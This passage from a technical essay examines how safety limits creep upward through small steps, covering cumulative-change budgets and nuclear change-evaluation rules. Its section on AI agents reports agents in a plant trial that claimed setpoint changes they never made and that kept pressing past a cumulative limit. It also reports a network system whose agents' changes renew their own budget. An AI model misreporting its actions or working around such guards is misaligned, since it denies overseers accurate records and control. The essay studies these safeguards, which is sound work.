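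One reply is that at least one setting must feel different from the one below it. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, imagine that the wearer records how each setting feels on many occasions. If setting 0 never hurt and every setting had the same record as the one below, setting 1,000 would never hurt either, but it does. So the record must change somewhere, perhaps from slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 to 19% at setting 11. The wearer should then ask whether $10,000 makes up for discomfort an extra 1% of the time.

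Someone may still say yes every time because each step adds so little pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore attribute this to a common shortcut in which people ignore any respect in which two options look alike and decide on the rest. The pain looks alike at each step, so people consider only the money, and a thousand ignored differences add up to agony. They argue that rational people would revise their preferences once they saw this. Reviewers who treat half a degree as "no real change" and then compare only the yields are using the same shortcut.

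Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that such records settle the matter. The wearer may care only about how he feels now, and a difference in frequencies doesn't mean that he feels any difference now. They also describe a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice is identical to the last, so there is no point at which smoking stops being worthwhile. Their solution relies on "vague projects", such as staying healthy, which have no definite moment of completion. Someone with such a project has to stop somewhere, even though no single step ruins it.

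A plant can resolve the smoker's case by comparing what each step gains with what it loses on average. If a step is worth $1,000 and adds a one in 100,000 chance of a $200 million accident, the average loss is $2,000, so the plant should refuse even the first step, however negligible the risk looks.

Defenders of the standard theory deny claim 1. Budolfson sets out their argument in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (2024). Each extra $10,000 matters less as the man gets richer, they argue, so at some setting it stops being worth the extra pain. Suppose the money he has at setting n is worth 30√n to him and the pain costs him n, in the same units. His net benefit is greatest at setting 225, where it is also 225 units. By setting 900 it has fallen to zero, and at 1,000 he is worse off than when he started.

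In this example, the step from 225 to 226 leaves him about 0.001 units worse off. Nobody could notice a loss that small against a total gain of 225, which fits Budolfson's doubt that the theory helps in practice. He argues that the man learns where the peak is only by experiencing the settings, and may not recognise it when he reaches it. Even someone who knew he was at the peak could be tempted by another $10,000.

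Chrisoula Andreou, whose book Budolfson was discussing, accepts that the loop can be rational. But she says people also sort outcomes into categories such as "great" and "terrible", and that it is irrational to end up in a worse category when a better one was available. Quinn advised deciding in advance where to stop and keeping to that decision. Both agree that the man sometimes has to refuse a step that looks better on its own.

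Unlike the self-torturer, plant operators can usually turn a setting back. But the self-torturer eventually feels the pain, whereas a controlled reactor can lose its stability margin without any change on the temperature display. He also gets both the money and the pain, while the people who gain from a hotter reactor may not be the ones working next to it.

### Ratchets that tighten, and good reasons to loosen

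Safety rules can also ratchet tighter. After an accident, managers add an alarm, an inspection or a lower limit, and few people later want to approve removing it. The feedback is lopsided here too, because people notice a missing precaution after an accident but rarely notice a useless one. Nuclear operators have a related complaint, that a safety improvement can reduce their freedom to make later changes. After the Alaska crash, the FAA's order cut the lubrication interval in one step to less than it had been in 1985. Few people would call that a mistake, but a plant that adds an alarm after every incident may end up with so many alarms that operators miss the important ones.

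Loosening a limit in steps can also be sound engineering. Part of a margin covers uncertainty, and that part can shrink as engineers learn more. Suppose they estimate that a catalyst fails at 360 K, with a standard deviation of 5 K, and set the limit two standard deviations lower, at 350 K. Tests then confirm the estimate and reduce the standard deviation to 2 K. With a limit of 356 K, the chance that the catalyst fails below the limit is now about 2.3%, the same as it was with the 350 K limit before the tests. The company could reach 356 K in several steps, one after each round of tests, without accepting more risk.

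If the original estimate was unbiased, new tests are as likely to lower it as to raise it, so on average this argument can justify raising the limit by only the 10 K that the engineers had set aside for uncertainty. A much larger rise needs some other explanation, such as better equipment. The tests must also be able to show that the limit should be lowered. If they had put the failure temperature at 353 K with a standard deviation of 2 K, the limit should have gone down to 349 K. Months of uneventful operation don't count as a test of this kind.

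### How plant records would show a ratchet

An auditor could look for one-way movement by listing every change to a limit over several years, with its date, old and new values and stated reason, and marking whether it moved the plant towards or away from danger. Setpoint moves need a separate list, taken from the control system's history, because most of them never go to review.

The simplest test is to count the moves in each direction. If the two directions are equally likely and the moves are independent, the chance that at least 15 out of 20 go towards danger is about 2%. Counting gives a tiny move the same weight as a large one, so the auditor should also divide the net displacement by the total size of all the moves. The result is 1 if every move went the same way. Twenty random moves of equal size would typically give about 0.22, whereas 15 one way and 5 the other give 0.5.

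The count can be misleading for several reasons. A project that raises six limits on the same day should count once, because it is one decision. An auditor who tests 50 variables at the usual 5% level should expect two or three to look one-way by chance. Some variables also follow a cycle. For example, operators may raise a furnace temperature for months as deposits build up in the tubes, then lower it after cleaning. The rising part of this cycle looks like a ratchet, so the auditor should compare the temperature just after each cleaning with the temperature just after the previous one.

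A record of limits moving in one direction doesn't show why they moved that way. If there was a plan, an early document should name the final value, and the moves should stop when they reach it. If the engineers had learned something, each change should cite a measurement that could have counted against it. The most direct evidence of a ratchet comes from cases where the reason for a change has since disappeared. Suppose staff raised ten alarm limits because of faulty sensors and later replaced all the sensors. If nine limits are still at their higher values, raising them was easier than lowering them again.

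## Budgets for total change

An audit can find a ratchet only after the limit or setpoint has moved. A cumulative-change budget acts earlier by capping the total change over many moves. A guard, which is software that checks each command before it reaches the plant, keeps a running total and blocks any move that would take the total past the cap. With a budget of 3 K and a step limit of 0.5 K, the example reactor could go from 350 to 353 K in six steps, and the guard would block the seventh.

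Whoever sets a budget for total change has to decide whether a change back toward the original value offsets an earlier change away from it, how long each change counts toward the total, whether several settings share one budget, and who may approve a larger budget.

### Net displacement or path length

Write x₀ for the reference, the value from which the guard measures change, and xₙ for the setting after n moves. A budget of B on net displacement requires, after every move,

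|xₙ − x₀| ≤ B.

A budget of S on path length, the total distance travelled, requires

|x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁| ≤ S.

Path length is never smaller than net displacement, so a path budget of 3 K also keeps the setting within 3 K of the reference. A limit on net displacement doesn't limit path length in the same way, because a setting can change many times and finish where it began. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) applies the same inequality to AI agents that update themselves. An agent's average score can differ by at most one between start and finish, but the changes along the way can add up to more than one.

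Suppose a controller raises a setpoint by 2 K, lowers it by 2 K and raises it by 2 K again. The setpoint is never more than 2 K from the reference, so the sequence stays within a net budget of 3 K. But the changes add up to a path length of 6 K, which exceeds a path budget of 3 K.

The first move leaves only 1 K of the path budget, so the guard would block the second move, which returns the plant to its original setting. One way to avoid this is to count only movement away from the reference. The sequence then counts as 4 K, and the guard blocks the third move instead of the second. Another is to allow an outward move only if enough budget remains for the return, which limits excursions to 1.5 K under a 3 K path budget.

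Net displacement is the right measure when the danger depends only on where the setting is. The example reactor's stability depends only on the setting, and its starting margin guarantees nine half-degree steps, so a net budget of 4.5 K would be safe. Path length suits cases where the movement itself does harm, as when repeated heating and cooling fatigues thick steel.

For a single setting with a fixed reference, a net budget is the same thing as a range limit running from x₀ − B to x₀ + B. It is still useful, because engineers often approve a wide range to cover every way of running the plant, and a controller may need much less. (If the reference moves, the permitted band moves with it.)

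### A path budget in nuclear law

US nuclear regulation contains a path budget, although it applies to a calculation rather than a setpoint. Reactor owners must calculate how hot the metal cladding around the fuel would get if the reactor lost its coolant, and the peak may not exceed 2,200 °F. Over the years, they revise their computer models and correct errors in them, which shifts the calculated peak. Under eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, a change or error is significant if it shifts that peak by more than 50 °F (28 °C). Smaller changes and errors are also significant if their absolute sizes add up to more than 50 °F.

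Corrections of +30 °F and −30 °F leave the answer unchanged, so a net budget would ignore them, but here they count as significant because their sizes add up to 60 °F. Counting them is sensible because two large errors that happen to cancel are a reason to check the model again.

An owner who exceeds the 50 °F allowance doesn't have to shut the plant down, but must report within 30 days, instead of waiting for the annual report, and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The count starts from the last acceptable model. The allowance is a fixed number of degrees, whereas the 10 percent rule in US nuclear guidance allows a share of whatever margin remains. Owners still do this accounting. For example, NRC's *Callaway, Unit 1, 10 CFR 50.46 Annual Report* (2026) includes a Missouri plant's assessment of how changes to its suppliers' models affected the peak temperature.

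A process plant could use a budget in the same way, as a signal for review. For example, after a setting had moved by a total of 3 K, the controller would have to wait until an engineer had compared the new setting with the design basis.

### Lifetimes, windows and pacing

A lifetime budget counts every move since the reference. A rolling window counts only recent ones:

total size of all moves between t − W and t ≤ S,

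where t is the present time and W the length of the window. Older moves drop out of the total, so the controller can make new ones. The table compares three budgets of 3 K.

| Budget of 3 K on | Up 2 K, down 2 K, up 2 K in one day | Up 0.5 K every Monday for ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Net displacement, lifetime | Passes | Fails at the seventh move |
| Path length, lifetime | Fails at the second move | Fails at the seventh move |
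| Path length in any seven days | Fails at the second move | Passes |

A budget should catch the weekly half-degree creep, which would raise the setpoint by 26 K in a year, but a rolling window never does. A window is a rate limit over a longer period and has the same weakness. Unlike an hourly limit, it lets a controller respond quickly to an upset and then forces it to pause. The window should roll, because if the count restarts every Monday, a controller can move the setpoint 3 K late on Sunday and another 3 K a few minutes later.

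A minimum waiting time between moves also limits the rate. With a step limit of 0.5 K, a 20-minute wait allows about 1.5 K an hour. *Parabolic optimal control problems with combinatorial switching constraints* (2024) treats a waiting time and a cap on total variation (the mathematical term for path length) as alternative constraints on a control that is either on or off. Every move of such a control has the same size, so a path budget caps the number of switches.

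A controller could use up a lifetime budget on its first day. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spreads a safety budget over the time available. Applied to setpoints, its basic formula is

largest next move = (budget − total so far) / (number of moves left).

The largest move the controller can make is the remaining budget divided by the number of moves left. With a budget of 3 K for twelve moves, the first move can be up to 0.25 K. If the controller leaves the setpoint unchanged for the first six moves, the limit rises to 0.5 K. This formula requires knowing the total number of moves in advance, which is possible for a batch but may not be for a refinery that runs for years.

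### Several settings on one budget

Separate budgets have the same gap as separate ranges. In the earlier example, three settings drew on one cooling system, and each used 40% of the spare capacity at the end of its range. A joint budget adds up their effects:

w₁ × |change in setting 1| + w₂ × |change in setting 2| + w₃ × |change in setting 3| ≤ 1,

where each weight w is the share of spare capacity that one unit of change uses. Two settings can now go to the ends of their ranges, using 80%, and the third can go only half way. The weights are the hard part. Choosing them takes the very analysis of combined effects that was missing when engineers checked each range by itself.

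How the guard combines the changes also matters. *Beyond Binary* (2026) adds up the absolute changes across settings but mentions alternatives, such as the square root of the sum of squares. With that measure, three changes that each use 40% of the cooling come to 69% and pass, although together they use 120%. The engineers at Indian Point 2 made the same mistake with instrument drift.

*Beyond Binary* also treats movement as a cost to weigh against other costs and does not cap it. This is a weak defence against creep, because the charge for a move applies once, while the benefit may recur every day. If an extra degree earns $500 a day, a charge of $5,000 per degree delays the move's profit by only ten days.

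### When the best setting moves

The most profitable setting in a plant can change with the weather, the feed or the age of a catalyst, and a path budget may stop a controller from following it. Patel (2026) proved in *When Is Tracking Affordable?* that if the budget is too small a fraction of the distance the best setting travels, no controller can keep up, even one given all of the setting's future moves in advance.

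In the proof, the best setting jumps back and forth between the two ends of its range. Suppose it jumps between 340 and 350 K a hundred times, at regular intervals. Following every jump takes 1,000 K of movement. A controller with a budget of 500 K can follow the first fifty jumps but then has to stay put. After that it is right half the time and 10 K off the other half, so its average error over the whole period is about 2.5 K. In Patel's simulations of this case, a near-optimal controller's average error fell linearly as the budget grew, and reached zero when the budget equalled the total distance the best setting travelled.

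That distance can overstate the difficulty. A best setting that wanders randomly in small steps has a long path but a much smaller spread, so a controller that hardly moves stays fairly close to it. Patel argues that the loss comes from how far the controller has to go. In the jumping example, a net budget of 5 K around 345 K would have caused no loss, since both ends lie within it.

A plant with large seasonal swings will use up a lifetime path budget on reasonable moves, and somebody will have to grant more.

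### Who may grant more

A cap on total change doesn't limit a controller that can renew its own budget, and this renewal can happen by accident. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes AI agents that manage a simulated mobile network. When users' data rates keep falling short of a target, a language model advises raising or lowering the target, and ordinary code calculates by how much. The change is the smallest of the calculated step, the maximum for a single step, the remaining budget, and the distances to a fixed floor and ceiling.

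The system's designers call this a lifetime budget, but their algorithm resets it at the start of each alert. (Their parameter list also defines it as a number of updates, not a distance.) An alert starts when too many readings miss the target and ends when few enough do. Lowering the target makes fewer readings miss it, so the agents' changes help to end the alert, and the next alert brings a new budget. Over many alerts, only the floor limits the total change. In a worked example, the minimum data rate drops from 7.00 to 6.92 megabits per second. Twenty-five alerts with one such step each would lower it to 5.00, unless it reached the floor first.

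*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) describes a stricter budget, counted in turns, for an AI agent that repairs programs for specialised chips. Each task starts with 480 turns. The software releases the remaining 120 only on objective evidence of progress, such as a complete test run that passes 90% of cases, and not because the agent asks for them.

A process plant would need evidence that further moves are safe, which a new calculation of the stability margin could provide. A higher yield shows only that the last moves were profitable, which is why the controller would make more of them. The decision to allow more moves should also rest with someone who doesn't earn a bonus on the yield.

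### A live trial on an air-handling plant

Joo and Kim (2026), of the Korea Institute of Energy Research, tried a cumulative limit on a real plant. Their paper, *Narrow and Deep*, is mainly about what an AI agent needs to know about a plant, but it also reports 14 live runs in which language-model agents changed the plant's setpoints. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber and uses commercial equipment of the kind found in industrial dry rooms.

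Every command went through a software layer outside the agent. The layer checked, in this order, whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the new value was within its permitted range, and whether a person had recently changed anything on the plant. A guard then checked absolute limits, step size, hourly change, cumulative change and the time since the last change. If the command passed, the layer wrote the value to the plant and read it back. It logged both accepted and refused commands.

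Joo and Kim let the agent change one setpoint in each run. They told it the goal but not which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn these from refusals. In eight runs, the goal was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, using a humidity setpoint. In the other six, the goal was to warm the chamber, using the setpoint for the supply air.

The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint that was not open in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one exceeded the step limit. Some refusals were inevitable because the agents had to discover the limits. But in one temperature run, the agent kept asking for more change after reaching the cumulative limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

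The nine refusals are the most useful result for understanding creep. The layer checked the range first, so all nine commands were for values inside the permitted range, and the range limit alone would have allowed them.

One of the dew-point runs shows why it matters whether a budget limits net displacement or path length. The agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, saw the dew point approach the upper part of its target band, and lowered the setpoint to 5.5%. The net displacement was 0.5 percentage points and the path length was 1.5. A path budget of one point would have blocked the sensible reduction to 5.5%. Joo and Kim do not say which of the two their cumulative limit measures.

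### What the cap cost

In the temperature runs, Joo and Kim asked for a rise of 0.6 °C and accepted anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C. The chamber eventually warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint, so the setpoint's permitted range of 15 to 21 °C would allow a rise of about 1 °C. The cumulative limit of 3 °C on setpoint changes allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C. That was enough to reach the accepted range but probably not the 0.6 °C requested, so an agent that took the request literally had a reason to keep asking for changes.

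The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs, including all eight dew-point runs, but this doesn't show that the cap allowed them enough change. Four temperature runs entered the band surprisingly fast, about an hour after the first command. The chamber has a time constant of about three hours, so if it responds in the usual exponential way, a 3 °C change should warm it by only about 0.15 °C in the first hour. Something else may also have been warming it. The two runs that missed the band are equally weak evidence about the cap, because both started with the chamber still warm from other experiments. In one of them, the agent issued no command for three hours.

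Whether a cap of this size is worthwhile depends on the plant. Here the cap gave up about a tenth of a degree in a test chamber. In a reactor where every degree is worth $500 a day, halving a 6 K range could cost $1,500 a day, and managers would soon ask for a larger change budget.

### Whose record to count from

A guard can enforce a budget only if it has a reliable record of which moves took place, and the agents' own reports were unreliable. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it noted that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

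Most runs used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. In a given run, 24% to 68% of its factual claims had no support in the readings or messages it had at the time. For gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model that checked the plant in every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. Even the lower rates are too high for the agent's reports to be used for bookkeeping. A guard that relied on them would count moves that never happened against the budget and miss real moves the agent didn't mention. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log should be the record.

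That log can still be incomplete, because operators at this plant can also change setpoints through its ordinary control software. One of the past incidents that Joo and Kim used to test the agents' diagnoses was a series of setpoint changes made from outside the agent's server. A path budget that adds up only the guard's own commands would miss such changes. A net budget is easier to enforce, because the guard can read the present value from the plant and subtract the reference, regardless of who made the changes.

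### Creep that the trial did not test

The live runs lasted hours, and the test software restored the original setpoint after each one, so the tests could not have shown creep over months. Joo and Kim also don't say when the cumulative limit resets. If it reset with every run and nobody restored the setpoint, two runs could move the supply air temperature from one end of its 6 °C range to the other.

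The agents might well have spread a change over several setpoints if more than one had been open at a time. Eleven of their fifteen commands for closed setpoints named the chilled-water temperature, which affects the supply air and through it the chamber. They had a good reason, since the plant's guidance is to adjust the two together. But if both setpoints had been open, each with its own 3 °C cap, the chamber could have moved further than one would expect from either cap, and only a joint budget would have counted the combined effect.

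### Other guards on AI agents

Live trials like this one are rare. The 2026 review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* examined 15 papers on control. Twelve used only simulations, two were office pilots, and one used past data from a real building.

Cumulative limits also seem to be uncommon, and several recent systems rely on checks of individual commands. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model sets heating and cooling targets for five zones of a simulated building every 15 minutes, and the software rejects any plan that breaks the constraints. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes an assistant at a California particle accelerator, where an operator must approve every change. The facility can also set ranges and list the variables the assistant may alter. Human approval is a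 strong check on a bad command, but an operator who approves twenty small changes over a month may never add them up.

*APEXA* (2026) runs five checks before an agent can move a motor at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. They cover the physical limit switches, software limits on position, moves of more than half the motor's range, speed, and how long the motor may run in one go. None of the checks adds up successive moves, so only the limits on position would bound the total change. A motor at 10% of its range could make two moves of 40% each and reach 90%, and the half-range check would pass both.

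## Limits that allow a share of the remaining margin

A rule can also slow creep by tying each permitted step to the margin that remains, so the steps shrink as the plant approaches its limit. US nuclear regulation does this for the radiation dose that people could receive in an accident. A plant's owner may raise the calculated dose without asking the regulator if the rise is at most a tenth of the gap between the current figure and the legal limit. Unlike a budget for total change, this test gives the owner a new allowance after every step.

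### When a nuclear plant needs permission

The rule is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59), which dates from 1962. Each nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand. The rule lets the owner change the equipment and procedures described in that report without the NRC's approval, provided the change stays below certain thresholds. Above them, the owner must apply for a licence amendment.

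Until 1999 an owner needed approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident. Taken literally, the rule covered even the smallest increase. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that revised the rule, concluded that this strict reading burdened the industry with no clear benefit to safety. The revised rule requires approval only for "more than a minimal increase".

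The rule itself does not define "minimal", but the notice supplies a numerical test for doses. A rise is minimal if it meets two conditions:

1. It is no more than 10% of the difference between the present calculated dose and the regulatory limit.
2. The new dose does not exceed the guideline value for that kind of accident in the Standard Review Plan, the handbook that NRC staff use to review licence applications.

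The radiation dose limit is 300 rem to the thyroid for someone at the plant's boundary and 5 rem to the whole body for operators in the control room. The guideline values are often much lower, such as 75 rem to the thyroid for a fuel-handling accident. The limits and guideline values apply to doses calculated for hypothetical accidents using deliberately cautious assumptions.

A change that fails the test may still be safe. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, stresses this in the final draft of its *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000). The owner's engineers must first conclude that a change is safe, and the rule then determines whether the NRC must check their work. Federal regulations set the dose limits, so the owner cannot change them the way a chemical company can change its own operating limits.

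### Ten percent of what is left

Suppose the calculated dose is 25 rem and the limit is 300, and ignore the guideline value for now. The gap is 275 rem, so the largest minimal rise is 27.5 rem, which takes the dose to 52.5. The gap is now 247.5 rem and the next rise can be 24.75. Each full step leaves 90% of the gap, so after n steps the gap is 275 × 0.9ⁿ and the dose is

300 − 275 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Full steps | Dose (rem) | Largest next rise (rem) | Share of the original gap used |
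|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 52.5 | 24.8 | 10% |
| 2 | 77.3 | 22.3 | 19% |
| 7 | 168.5 | 13.2 | 52% |
| 22 | 272.9 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 44 | 297.3 | 0.3 | 99% |

The dose never reaches 300 rem, whereas fixed steps of 27.5 rem would reach it in ten. But more than half of the gap is gone after seven steps, and about 90% after 22. A smaller share only delays this. At 5% a step, it takes 45 steps to use 90% of the gap, and at 1% it takes 230.

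In a process plant, the same rule could keep a setting inside its limit but leave it with little protection. If each step from 350 K used 10% of the remaining distance to the stability boundary at about 356.5 K, the example reactor would never cross it. But after 22 steps it would be at about 355.9 K. If the temperature controller then failed, a sudden rise of less than 3 K could set off a runaway, compared with 12 K at the start.

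### Where the guideline value stops the sequence

Creep in the fuel-handling dose ends much sooner when the guideline value is included. The first full step raises the dose from 25 to 52.5 rem. A second full step would raise it to 77.25 rem, which is over the guideline of 75, so the owner can add only 22.5 rem without approval. After these two changes, the owner can't raise the dose further without approval, although 82% of the original gap to the legal limit remains.

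The protection this gives depends on the accident. The table applies both conditions to four cases. Three of the starting doses come from the NRC's examples, and the 25 rem in the third row is an assumption.

| Accident | Starting dose (rem) | Guideline (rem) | Limit (rem) | Where repeated minimal rises end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling | 25 | 75 | 300 | 75, at the second change |
| Burst steam generator tube | 25 | 30 | 300 | 30, at the first change |
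| Burst tube after an earlier release of iodine into the coolant | 25 | 300 | 300 | Just under 300, after many changes |
| Loss of coolant, dose in the control room | 4 | None given | 5 | Just under 5, after many changes |

For a burst tube after an earlier iodine release, the guideline equals the full legal limit, so it adds no further restriction. In the NRC's control-room example, the legal limit is also the only cap, but the permitted steps are small. From 4 rem, a tenth of the remaining gap is 0.1 rem, so a proposed rise to 4.5 rem would need approval.

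Some plants already had calculated doses above a guideline when the rule changed. The NRC treats a difference of about 0.1 rem as within the error of the calculation, so a plant at 77 rem may go to 77.1 without approval but not to 77.2. But NEI measures each increase from the latest calculation on file, so once that figure is 77.1 rem, the plant may go to 77.2 without approval. Above the guideline, the test therefore becomes an ordinary step limit, although adding one rem would take ten changes.

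### One change or two

Whether a change passes can depend on how the owner divides it up. In one of the NRC's examples, a proposed change would raise the fuel-handling dose from 25 to 65 rem. The new dose would be below the guideline of 75 rem, but the increase is too large to count as minimal. If the owner makes the same change in two equal steps, each increase counts as minimal and passes.

| Change in dose (rem) | Rise (rem) | 10% of the gap to 300 (rem) | Needs approval? |
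|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 65 | 40 | 27.5 | Yes |
| 25 to 45 | 20 | 27.5 | No |
| 45 to 65 | 20 | 25.5 | No |

The plant ends up in the same condition either way, but only the single change goes to the NRC.

Under NEI guidance on linked changes, an owner can evaluate several changes together if they depend on each other or address the same problem. For instance, if a larger pump needs more cooling water, the pump and cooling changes belong in one evaluation. An inspector could fairly object if an owner split such a project to keep each part under 10%. But the guidance describes joint evaluation as appropriate and does not expressly forbid splitting.

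The NRC had worried more about the opposite practice, in which an owner bundles several changes into one evaluation. A reduction in one place could then offset an increase elsewhere, and the bundle might pass when one of its parts would not. The guidance therefore requires owners to evaluate unrelated changes separately, even when they are made at the same time. This prevents offsetting, but it also means that two unrelated modifications adding 20 rem each will both pass, even when nobody is trying to avoid a review.

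Teams working separately can also overlook each other's changes. If two teams both started from 25 rem, each could add 27.5 rem and the plant would end at 80 rem, above the guideline. The 1999 rule addresses this by requiring each evaluation to account for changes made since the last update of the safety report, but the later team has to know what the earlier one changed.

Adding up all the rises since the NRC last approved the dose would remove the advantage of splitting a change into smaller ones. A total rise of 40 rem would exceed 27.5 rem whether it came from one change or two. But owners would then send more changes for review, including many small, unrelated ones, and the NRC revised the rule to reduce the burden of such reviews.

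### Wallis's objection

Repeated use of the 10% test was disputed before the NRC adopted the test. The commission had asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, to comment on the final draft. The ACRS letter, *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), recommended issuing the rule once the NRC had dealt with several concerns. One was that the choice of 10% "lacks sufficient justification". The committee also wanted the NRC to explain how it would keep frequent use of the test from eroding margins.

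In added comments, Graham Wallis, a member of the committee, supported the aim of the revision but pointed out that repeatedly reducing the margin by 10%, or by any other percentage, eventually brings it effectively to zero. If the purpose was to let plants approach their limits "at a manageable rate", he suggested, the NRC should perhaps say so. That might be the right policy, but he thought it was very different from allowing only minimal change.

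Wallis also asked whether the reason for the margin still applied. Engineers had originally kept plants well away from their limits because their predictions were uncertain. Using some of that margin makes sense if the uncertainty has fallen enough that the plant is no more likely to cross the limit than before. Wallis knew of no argument that it had fallen that much.

If the calculated dose is 25 rem, the true dose could be 12 times as high before it exceeded the 300 rem limit. At 75 rem it could be four times as high, and at 273 rem only about 10% higher. If the calculation remains as uncertain as it was before, each increase in the calculated dose makes it more likely that the true dose would exceed the limit, even though the calculated dose never does.

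Some of Wallis's colleagues replied that the guideline value limits the total rise as well as each individual rise, and so preserves an adequate margin. Others on the committee thought the worry about the 10% figure was excessive. The guideline argument is correct for the fuel-handling accident, where creep stops at 75 rem. It is much weaker where the guideline equals the legal limit or there is no separate guideline, so Wallis's arithmetic applies there in full.

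The NRC argued that it had chosen its dose limits and guidelines conservatively, so a minimal rise would not change its judgement that the plant was safe. This is a reasonable answer to the point about uncertainty as long as the dose stays below a cautious guideline. If the NRC would have licensed a new plant at 74 rem, an older plant whose dose has crept from 25 to 74 rem is no worse than the new one. The owner has used up a margin that the NRC never required. But the argument holds only if the guideline is cautious enough to cover all the uncertainty, including errors that nobody has found yet.

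It also does not explain why 10% is the right share. During the consultation, some companies wanted 20%, which would have let an owner go from 25 rem to the 75 rem guideline in a single change. Others thought owners should need approval only at the limit. The NRC rejected that option because it wanted the chance to confirm an owner's analysis before a large change was made. The 10% figure is therefore a judgement about how much the regulator should check, and no calculation in the notice shows that it is safer than 8% or 12%.

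### When an improvement costs the owner room

Some companies objected that the test could penalise them for earlier improvements. Suppose the fuel-handling dose is 50 rem, and the owner installs a better filter that brings it down to 15. Later the filter becomes expensive to maintain and the owner wants to remove it. The dose would go back up to 50 rem, a rise of 35, but 10% of the gap is only 28.5, so the owner needs approval to return to a dose that the NRC had already accepted.

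The improvement raises the permitted step from 25 to 28.5 rem, because the gap to the limit is wider, but it lowers the highest dose the owner can reach in one change from 75 to 43.5 rem. An owner who expects to need the lost room later has a reason not to install the filter, or at least not to claim credit for it in the safety analysis. A production target that rises after a good year creates a similar disincentive.

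The companies had a point, but the extra review is useful because the NRC may have approved other changes since the filter was installed, on the understanding that the dose was 15 rem. An owner determined to avoid the review can also remove the filter's benefit in two stages, since an increase to 43.5 rem and a later one to 50 rem each pass the numerical test.

### Ten percent of a growing number

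The revised rule also covers increases in how often accidents happen and how likely equipment is to fail. Owners usually judge these increases qualitatively. Under NEI's guidance, a calculated increase in the frequency of an accident counts as minimal if it is no more than 10% of the present frequency. It also counts as minimal if the resulting frequency stays below one in a million a year or another threshold that applies to the plant.

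Unlike the 10% for doses, this 10% is a share of the risk and not of the remaining margin, so each increase makes the next permitted increase larger. Eight rises of 10% more than double the frequency (1.1⁸ = 2.14), and 25 multiply it by almost 11. Under the alternative threshold, a single change could make an accident with a frequency of one in 100 million a year almost 100 times as frequent, although it would still be very rare.

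For equipment, the guidance requires approval if the calculated likelihood of a malfunction more than doubles. Ten successive doublings would multiply that likelihood by 1,024. The guidance applies this test mainly to individual components, and doubling the failure rate of a whole system may fail the test for accident frequency. For example, doubling the likelihood that emergency power fails would probably increase the frequency of a total loss of power at the plant by more than 10%.

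Other conditions limit the growth. The owner must still meet design codes and may not reduce the number of independent backup systems without approval. Changes also may not move an accident into a more frequent category, such as from "not expected during the plant's life" to "expected once". But these categories are broad, so an accident could become many times more frequent without changing category.

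### Counting risk across the whole plant

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a different way to measure accumulated change. It combines the probabilities of many equipment failures and human errors into a few overall figures. The main one is core damage frequency, an estimate of how often an accident would badly damage the reactor's fuel. If two modifications in different parts of the plant each make core damage slightly more likely, the core damage frequency includes both increases.

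The NRC's main guide to using these figures is Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes that its staff review and approve. NRC (1997) described the draft guide's principle that "proposed increases in risk and their cumulative effect" should be small and not breach the agency's safety goals. An owner using this approach also tracks the cumulative impact of its changes. The accuracy of that total depends on the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) behind it, and the current version of the guide, *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, refers owners to a separate guide for deciding whether a PRA is acceptable.

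Earlier changes are included in the risk figure only if the owner adds them to the risk assessment. If an owner modifies a pump but leaves the old pump in the assessment, the next change is measured from an outdated figure. The NRC's proposal for alternative rules on emergency cooling would require owners to update their assessments periodically to make sure that the cumulative effect on risk stayed insignificant.

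Newer reactor designs have a separate process. NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026) announced Regulatory Guide 1.261, issued in June 2026. The guide endorses, with some clarifications, an industry method described in NEI's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024). According to NRC's *TIRICE and TIMaSC*, owners can use this method to decide whether a change needs approval if their reactor was licensed under a particular risk-based approach for designs that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. To prevent creep, a risk-based test of this kind needs, in addition to a PRA, either a cap on the total or a comparison with a risk figure that stays fixed while the plant changes.

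A month later the NRC proposed to bring risk figures into section 50.59 itself. The committee's review, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), gives the proposed limits per reactor-year:

| Measure | Largest increase from one change | Cap on cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
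| Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100,000 |

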